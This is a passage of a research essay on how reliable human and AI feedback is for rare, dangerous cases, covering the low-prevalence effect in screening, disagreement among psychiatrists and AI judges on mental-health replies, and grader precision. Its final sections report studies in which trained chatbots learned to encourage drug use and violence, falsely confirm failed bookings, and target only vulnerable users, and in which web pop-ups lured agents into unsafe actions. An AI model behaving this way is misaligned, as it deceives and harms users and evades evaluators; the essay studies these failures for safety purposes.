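One experiment reached about 1% prevalence with experts doing their ordinary jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly, raising prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported spotting one. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

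Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They could not have raised prevalence to 50% in a working clinic without everyone noticing, and nobody could read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory session. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Workload and interruptions might still explain part of the gap.

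A pure criterion shift also doesn't fit the error rates exactly. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had discriminated as well in the clinic as in the laboratory (a d′ of about 1.8), a criterion strict enough to produce 30% misses should have cut false alarms to about 10%. The clinic rates imply a d′ of about 1.4, so the radiologists may also have discriminated somewhat less well there, although 50 normal cases are too few to be sure.

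This result counts against the guess in the debate-based safety case that people may err less when an error would be more severe, because the radiologists missed more cancers in the setting where they thought lives were at stake.

The best data on still rarer targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated luggage for banned objects. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) used records from the game. When an object appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it in 92% of cases, but when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they found it in only 27%, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). These figures come from about 200 million trials. However, the rare and common objects differed, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each was to see, and players of a phone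 game have little to lose.

Mitroff and Biggs also point out that a rare category can contain much rarer kinds of case. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms, but one of its signs, a distortion of the breast's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. If people adjust to how often they see each sign, they would miss this one more often than the overall rate of cancer suggests.

Rarity does not always increase misses. Nakashima and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no such increase, even among novices, and suggest that their task may have been too easy. This explanation is plausible because, in signal detection theory, a stricter criterion adds fewer misses when cases are easier to judge. Moving the criterion from 0 to 0.8 raises misses by about 26 percentage points when d′ = 2, but by only about 9, from 2.3% to 11.5%, when d′ = 4.

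### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also lead people to raise more false alarms, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which they miss more cases. In 2018 Levari and colleagues described prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its members become scarce. For example, people sorting dots that range from purple to blue begin to call purplish dots blue when blue ones become rare.

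Feedback largely determines which of the two effects appears. Caruso and colleagues recount that Lyu and colleagues gave people sorting tasks of this kind in 2021 and found that people widened the category without feedback and became stricter with it. A long run of "no" answers may lead people to doubt their idea of the target if nobody confirms the answers, but teaches them that targets are rare if someone confirms each one.

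The type of task also matters. People widen a category most reliably when they classify items one at a time along a continuous scale, with no clear boundary between the categories. In visual search, withholding feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. People watching for road hazards, and both novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells, became stricter only when they received feedback. In a large study of skin lesions, judges without feedback widened the category only slightly.

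People can also learn without feedback that targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells and received no feedback after some practice rounds. Before each block, the experimenters told them what share of the cells was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Beliefs about prevalence therefore seem to matter more than feedback itself, which is one of several ways to form them.

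### Remedies and their costs

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists several, including making people respond more slowly and showing them half the display at a time. Letting people correct a hasty keypress eliminated the effect in one experiment, but other researchers could not replicate this.

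Wolfe and colleagues had more success in 2007 with bursts of trials in which targets were common. Volunteers searched 1,000 luggage images at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 additional images, in which half contained a target and feedback followed each response. The volunteers then missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But they also raised more false alarms, so their ability to discriminate (d′) stayed about the same, and they had to search 40% more images. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. They also cite two later studies in which bursts did improve discrimination, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cervical cells.

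Probe trials spread known targets through the work instead of bunching them together. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested them in four experiments with students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. Half of the students also received 50 probes, each containing a T that the computer circled after the response. For these students, the probes raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. They found more Ts in ordinary trials than they did without probes, about the same gain as from a burst of 50 trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

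In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. But they did not improve at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes, which is a serious limitation.

Eye tracking in the third experiment, with 32 students, suggested that the probes worked by making students better at choosing where to look. Probes raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students looked at about as many items as before when no target was present (16.8 compared with 16.5). They started with items that resembled the more frequently probed letter, and the share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

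The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the probes needed feedback to help. Overall, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. The share rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second increase could be due to chance. Students who received feedback did better overall, but feedback did not measurably change the benefit of the probes. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

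In the last two experiments, probes eliminated only about a fifth of the misses, and the fourth experiment required a third more trials. The extra work need not grow much when real targets are rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, one probe for every nine real cases would raise the experienced prevalence to about 10%, and one for every three to about 25%. Airports already use a similar system, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that did not, but data on screeners' performance are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

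Second readers are another common remedy, and the evidence on them conflicts. Some experiments found that they reduce the effect, while Wolfe's 2007 study found that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Chen and Howe compared the two remedies at equal workload. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went into extra images with known targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The known targets made people more willing to report a target, but neither of two small experiments found clear evidence that people were better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

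Adding more readers can even raise the miss rate. In the blood-cell experiment where individuals missed 51% of rare cancerous cells, Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven people missed more than a typical individual did. If three independent judges each miss 60% of targets, the majority misses 65%. Voting corrects errors only when most voters are right, and a shared belief that targets are rare makes every voter more likely to say that none is present.

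Having an AI system read the images first doesn't guarantee that a cancer will be found either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the human second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them and had correctly flagged the other 13, but the human dismissed those warnings. The sample contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so the study cannot show how much rarity contributed to the misses.

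Rewarding people more for finding rare targets helps somewhat. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, asked online volunteers to search for three targets at once and gave more points for the rarer ones. The volunteers were faster and missed fewer targets than with equal rewards, but rarity still affected them more than reward did. Earlier experiments on rewards had mixed results. False feedback also helps to a limited extent. When researchers told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly reported none, the participants found more real targets but raised more false alarms.

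Employers could also choose better searchers. In tests of 141 students, Peltier and Becker found that five measures, including visual memory and performance at 50% prevalence, accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy at 10% prevalence. People whom the measures predicted would do better found more targets without raising more false alarms.

In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the effect disappeared when participants picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. It came back when another team added a second step, in which participants decided whether the item they had picked really was a target.

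### From images to AI feedback

Epping and colleagues tested whether the low-prevalence effect passes from people who label data to AI systems trained on their labels. They ran contests on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast, the cancerous type. Two-thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of these were blasts for every participant. The other third had known answers. Participants received feedback on these images, and their answers to them determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the known images for some participants and 50% for others.

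When 20% of the known images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images they were labelling. When 50% did, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although the share of blasts in the images to be labelled was the same in both conditions. In the 20% condition, labels that combined yes-or-no answers from nine people still missed 28% of blasts, and image-recognition networks trained on those labels missed 24%, so most of the labellers' bias carried over to the networks.

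Asking for probabilities made a correction possible. Epping and colleagues transformed each probability p into a new one, f, with the formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. If α = 1 and β = 1.1, a probability of 30% becomes 56%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". In the 20% condition, correcting each person's answers separately left individuals missing about 60% of blasts. Also correcting the average of nine people's answers cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. This worked much better than any of the behavioural remedies, but it requires enough cases with known answers to fit the formula.

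Applying these findings to people who review chatbot conversations is an inference. Participants judged each blood cell from one small picture, but whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous may depend on a hint forty messages earlier. Crises are also about 200 times rarer than the blast cells in this experiment.

The likely error depends on the reviewers' task. Looking through long transcripts for a harmful passage resembles visual search, so reviewers will probably miss more of these passages if they know they are rare, or if feedback keeps confirming that they were right to find nothing. Grading replies from harmless to harmful is closer to sorting dots. Reviewers who do this without feedback may instead start to call mild replies harmful as seriously harmful ones become rare.

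The comparisons used in RLHF may be less vulnerable to this effect. A judge who picks the better of two replies does not have to decide whether either is harmful, much like the participants who picked the item most resembling a target. But this helps only with the choice itself, and a judge who isn't looking for danger may never notice what makes one reply worse. A monitor who must decide whether to raise an alarm still has to make a yes-or-no judgment.

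Companies could insert known harmful conversations into reviewers' work as probes, but the experiments with letters suggest that practice on conversations with suicidal users might not help reviewers notice other problems, such as a user losing touch with reality. Someone must also decide the right answer to each probe, which is difficult when clinicians disagree. A company that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the conversations are harmful may underestimate how many they miss at work. The radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in such a batch belonged to the group that missed 30% at work.

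AI reviewers may miss rare errors for a different reason: they check less. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written financial briefs and could look up lines in company accounts to check them. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. The model caught 32% of the faulty briefs with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

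## How well do experts and AI judges agree on the most dangerous cases?

Because of the low-prevalence effect, a reviewer who searches thousands of conversations for a harmful reply may never notice it. A psychiatrist asked to rate one reply to a suicidal user is already looking at the dangerous case, so rarity can't explain a mistake. The mistake must come from how hard the case is or from what is at stake. Such replies have no answer key, so researchers measure how much experts agree. When two experts give the same reply opposite ratings, either one is wrong or there is no single right rating for an AI system to learn.

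### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and recommends professional help. Beforehand, they practised using the scales together for 90 minutes. They didn't know which model had written each reply.

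The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_residual)

V_replies is the variance between replies, V_raters is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V_residual is the remaining variance, from sources such as one rater's dislike of a particular phrase. If all raters agreed on the score for each reply, the ICC would be 1. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

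Every factor fell below that threshold. The ICC ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, with 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. For all factors combined, it was 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the raters rather than the replies.

Averaging several raters makes a score more stable. The reliability of the mean of k raters is:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

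For three psychiatrists and an ICC of 0.27, the formula gives a reliability of 0.53 for their average rating. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, and for boundaries it would take 32. High reliability means that another panel of the same size would produce a similar average, but that average could still be wrong.

Jafari and colleagues measured how much the psychiatrists disagreed about each reply by averaging the distances of its three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, for example, while scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average was 0.60 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, but only 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest of any topic. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm,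 although these topics made up only a fifth of the set.

Disagreement was marginally higher for replies about hallucinations (0.602) than for those about suicide and self-harm (0.598), which the paper's abstract ranks first. This hardly matters, since a user who is hallucinating may be in danger too. A better reason for caution is that disagreement did not rise steadily with symptom severity. It was highest for severe cases (0.55), but slightly higher for mild ones (0.51) than for moderate ones (0.50). The scale's ceiling could also reduce disagreement. If nearly all the ADHD replies were harmless, all three psychiatrists would give them the top score of 5 for harm.

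### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists consistently scoring higher than others. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. A scored a reply higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

This gap also made a second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, negative for boundaries, at −0.20. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The negative value means that two psychiatrists' scores for the same reply were typically further apart than two scores drawn at random from all the scores, because a random draw often picks two of C's scores of 2.

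Interviews with the three experts suggested why their scores differed. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply might make a person close the chat and never ask for help again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are principled differences that further training or discussion would not resolve, and that averaging the scores produces a standard none of the three holds.

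The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion for boundaries. Under the scoring guide, a reply gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, and A and C may simply have scored such replies differently. Asking separately whether the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and whether it recommended care might have removed most of the disagreement, leaving only how much a missing disclaimer matters.

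The paper also misreads its own harm scale. It takes C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw the most danger, but in the scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C therefore saw the least danger of the three raters and B saw the most, even though C was the strictest on empathy and boundaries. An overall average conceals that a rater may be strict in those areas but lenient about harm.

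Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would be over time. They also judged each reply on its own, as a response to an invented message. B explained that the same reply might suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it.

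### Clinicians with a checklist

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found far better agreement on conversations about suicide. They tested VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation in which one AI model plays a user talking to a chatbot and another judges the chatbot. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns from ten user profiles whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of AI. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

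The three clinicians agreed well overall, with an alpha of 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82) and identical ratings from all three 75% of the time. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of 229 disagreements.

The choice of statistic does not explain the difference between the two studies. Jafari and colleagues also report alpha, which was 0.15 over all factors.

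The mix of cases probably explains some of the difference in agreement. Both alpha and the ICC compare disagreement with the overall spread of scores, so they fall when nearly every case gets a similar score. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians' ratings varied widely, with 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% potentially harmful and 12% not relevant. The psychiatrists' harm scores bunched near the safe end, with averages from 3.9 to 4.8, leaving little variation between replies in the ICC calculation.

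*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of agreement measure can matter. Clinicians and four AI judges scored ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health messages. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), calculated from each chatbot's average scores, was between 0.26 and 0.69 for safety, depending on the judge, and between 0.86 and 0.92 for informativeness. By that measure, safety was one of the attributes on which the AI judges did worst. By mean squared error, it was the one on which they did best, with 0.45 to 0.55 compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for empathy. The two results are compatible because clinicians gave every chatbot an average safety score between 4.4 and 5, so a judge could come close to each score without being able to tell which chatbot was safer.

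The VERA-MH clinicians also read whole conversations, in which a user's situation had time to become clear, while the psychiatrists read one exchange. But the wording of the questions seems most likely to be the main cause. The VERA-MH form breaks the judgment into 30 items, many of them about something a reader can point to, such as whether the chatbot offered a working crisis line.

Work on real messages supports this explanation. For *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 608 posts by people describing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or despair. Six mental health professionals answered five yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies to a sample of these posts, including whether the chatbot checked for risk and whether it referred the user elsewhere. Their agreement was 0.70 on kappa, which, like alpha,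 is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. So professionals can agree about replies to people in real distress if the questions are narrow enough.

No one has had one panel rate the same replies with both kinds of form, which would settle the matter. The VERA-MH clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer and culture may have raised agreement. Checklists also have a drawback, because raters can agree that a reply contains every required element even if it is cold in the way psychiatrist B feared would drive the user away.

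OpenAI published a simpler figure in October 2025, after psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many replies they approved, because some agreement happens by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

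If two clinicians each approve half the replies, they agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair, but its account doesn't give the approval rate.

### What AI judges miss

AI judges agreed with the VERA-MH clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

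GPT-4o understated the risk in 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), meaning that a clinician saw high potential for harm and the model chose "best practice" or "suboptimal". But clinicians saw high potential for harm in only about 322 of the pairs, so the model missed about 19% of them. Of these two percentages, only the miss rate measures how well the model would protect a suicidal user. Against the majority rating, the four judges caught between 77% and 85% of harmful behaviour.

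GPT-4o also made 53 errors in the opposite direction, about 6% of the pairs in which such an error could occur, by rating something harmful that a clinician considered best practice or merely suboptimal. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in an average, but GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians on whether chatbots guided users to human care and more lenient on whether they asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Failing to ask was the chatbots' most frequent serious fault, occurring in half of the conversations by GPT-4o's own count.

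AI judges agreed with clinicians more when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it than at lower levels of risk and disclosure. The groups were small, but the pattern is plausible because a plain statement of intent is easier to recognise than a hint. Agreement also varied with the chatbot being tested. With GPT-4o as judge, alpha was 0.92 for GPT-4o's own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's, so validation on one chatbot may not hold for another.

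In other studies, AI judges erred in both directions on safety:

- *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four AI judges were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians.
- *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that a panel of AI judges came within one point of clinicians' scores 79% of the time on clinical safety, the lowest figure of six dimensions. But here the AI panel was the stricter side, by almost a full point on average.
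- Badawi and colleagues' four judges were all more lenient than clinicians on safety, by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

In the study by Badawi and colleagues, AI judges were less lenient on safety than on empathy, where their leniency was 0.58 to 0.82 points, but safety scores had little room to rise. For the chatbots that o4-mini judged, clinicians took an average of 0.28 points off a perfect safety score, while o4-mini took off 0.03. Its average safety score would therefore barely reflect the faults that clinicians found.

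Agreement also varies widely between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis, three AI judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations between AI judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94. The low values came mostly from open-ended counselling and complex clinical texts, but the highest came from a test of psychosocial safety, so danger alone does not seem to make AI judges unreliable. Correlation can also overstate agreement, because a judge that scores every reply one point too high still gets a correlation of 1.

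A checklist that helps human experts agree may help an AI judge less. On the real posts that Cai and colleagues collected, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the experts' at only about 0.45, even though the model had the same five questions and worked examples of how experts reason. The correlation for earlier methods was 0.1 to 0.2.

AI judges are at least consistent with themselves. When Bentley and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same conversations, alpha between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other (0.87) more than either agreed with the clinicians' majority rating (0.81 and 0.82), so they may share some errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* also found that adding judges did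 not make the verdicts more valid.

These errors affect the published scores of deployed systems. OpenAI used AI models to grade its tests of unsafe replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In a related automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

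The reported 9% failure rate could be too high or too low, depending on the grader's errors. Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly fails 6% of good ones, roughly as GPT-4o did in the VERA-MH study. A chatbot that really fails 4% of the time would then appear to fail 9% of the time (0.8 × 4% + 0.06 × 96%), and almost two-thirds of the recorded failures would be false. If the grader still caught 80% of bad replies but never failed a good one, a measured 9% would mean a true rate of about 11%. OpenAI's grader may be much better than this. But as a chatbot improves, false alarms make up more of its measured failure rate, which makes further improvement hard to detect.

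### Reward models on dangerous and ordinary prompts

Reward models are the judges whose scores shape a chatbot most directly, and on one leading test they do better on safety than on most other things. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges gave the highest score to the best of four replies to a prompt. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The top models scored 88–97% on safety, 62–90% on mathematics and only 35–66% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

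This is the clearest evidence against the idea that feedback is always worst where the stakes are highest, but a reward model could get full marks on the safety questions simply by preferring refusals. Each question offers one reply that does not comply with the user's request and three that do, and the reply that does not comply is always correct. Someone who hints at suicide, by contrast, often isn't asking for anything a chatbot could refuse, and a flat refusal to engage could itself do harm.

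The scores may also be fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of their inputs and found that nearly all had serious weaknesses on safety questions, including those from RewardBench 2.

Older models were much worse at judging whether an AI agent's actions were safe than whether they were competent. In *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models two possible next steps in a task and asked which was better. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time on planning questions but 39% on safety questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71% on planning and 22% on safety. Guessing would give 50%, so both models chose the unsafe step more often than the safe one.

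Most of the trouble came from web pages with pop-ups designed to lure an agent into an unsafe action. GPT-4o chose the safe step on only 17.5% of these, compared with 61% for hazards in physical settings such as a home, probably because the judge saw the same screen as the agent and was misled by the same pop-up. Such an attack is worse than ordinary difficulty because it both makes the case dangerous and corrupts the feedback. However, the test contained only 182 safety items, and Men and colleagues had filtered out the easier comparisons. The models also date from 2024, so newer judges may do much better.

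In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked a widely used Anthropic set of human comparisons, of the kind used to train reward models, against eight high-scoring reward models. More than half of the models disagreed with the human choice in 39% of the comparisons about harmlessness, but in only 21% of those about helpfulness.

When three new annotators judged a sample and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", they agreed with one another more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, and they often agreed that both replies were bad. The judges here could recognise the danger, but the original format forced them to prefer one of two harmful replies and gave them no way to report that both were bad. Their preferences therefore gave little information about what a good reply would have been.

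### When almost every alarm is false

Evaluators have to find conversations with people in crisis before they can judge a chatbot's replies. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its figure for weekly users is higher, at 0.15%, partly because a person in crisis may also send many messages about other things.

Suppose a grader catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, 500 show signs of suicidal thoughts and 999,500 do not. The grader flags:

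0.95 × 500 + 0.01 × 999,500 = 475 + 9,995 = 10,470

Recall is 95%, but only 475 of the 10,470 flagged messages are real cases, so precision is 4.5%. False alarms outnumber real cases among the flagged messages 21 to 1 because there are so many harmless messages that can be flagged by mistake.

A stricter criterion would cut the false alarms at the cost of recall. The grader above has a d′ of about 4, and moving its criterion gives:

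| False-alarm rate | Recall | Real messages found | Real messages missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 405 | 95 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 300 | 200 | 100 | 75% |

A grader whose alarms are right three times out of four therefore misses two in five of the people it is meant to detect. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. The graders in the table also do better than the VERA-MH judge, whose error rates imply a d′ of about 2.4, though that judge had a different task, which was to rate a chatbot's behaviour.

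A second grader could check every message the first one flags. If it has the same error rates as the grader in the top row, and its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, it keeps 451 of the 475 real messages and only 100 of the 9,995 false alarms, which raises precision to 82%. But if both graders mistake song lyrics and crime novels for confessions, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

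The same arithmetic makes it hard to know how common these conversations are. Counting the flagged messages in the example would give a prevalence of 1.05%, 21 times too high. An estimate as low as 0.05% requires a very low false-alarm rate, a correction for errors, or checks by people. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

Harmful replies are rarer still. If the chatbot mishandles one in twenty of the 500 messages, there are 25 harmful replies in a million. A grader that looked for them directly, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 24 of them, along with 10,000 harmless replies. People who then reviewed the flagged replies would see a harmful one about once in 400, rare enough that the low-prevalence effect would probably occur again.

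When harmful cases are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false, but a benchmark in which a quarter of the cases are harmful does not show this. In the VERA-MH study, roughly four in five of GPT-4o's "high potential for harm" ratings matched a clinician's. If recall (81%) and the false-alarm rate (6%) stayed the same but only 0.05% of cases were harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

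### Whose feedback is worst in dangerous cases?

The strongest evidence that danger itself makes feedback worse comes from human experts giving broad ratings of quality, and mostly from one panel of three psychiatrists. Clinicians who answered specific questions agreed well about suicide, so experts can agree even when lives are at stake. AI judges and reward models do better when the danger is easy to see. They do well on open statements of intent and on requests that call for a refusal, but older models did very badly on attacks built to deceive the viewer.

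None of these studies separates the effect of danger on agreement from the effect of difficulty. The psychiatrists may have disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD only because suicidal users are harder to advise. Researchers could test this by having the same judges use the same form on two sets of conversations, one with a faint hint that the user plans to end their life, and the other with an equally faint hint of something low-stakes, such as that the user has already tried restarting the computer.

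## What does training do with feedback that is wrong in a few cases?

Training can turn a rare mistake in the feedback into a common behaviour. A reward model may score almost every reply in its data correctly, but a chatbot trained on those scores learns to produce whatever gets a high score, including replies that get one by mistake.

The usual objective is the mean reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model gives reply y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), the policy that does best on this objective is:

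π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one reply in 10,000 encourages something dangerous, and the reward model scores these replies one point above all the others. With β = 0.2, training multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, and they make up 1.5% of replies. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they make up 69%. A test of the reward model on the original chatbot's replies would probably have missed the error, because it affected only one reply in 10,000.

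The formula applies to each prompt separately and does not include how often the prompt occurs. If judges reward a harmful reply only in crises, ideal training would produce that reply in every crisis, however rare crises are. Real training is less thorough, because the model gets less training on rare prompts and cannot be rewarded for a harmful reply it never produces. Researchers therefore have to measure how far rarity protects people. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

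### Harm aimed at 2% of users

The central experiment on rare users comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of the same model played the users in three of the four tasks, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the fourth. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

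At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win approval by harmful means. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. It left out the risks when people asked whether to try gambling or smoking, and it agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

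Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users gameable, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user. These notes described gameable users as, for example, easily convinced by the therapist, and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and treated the rest appropriately.

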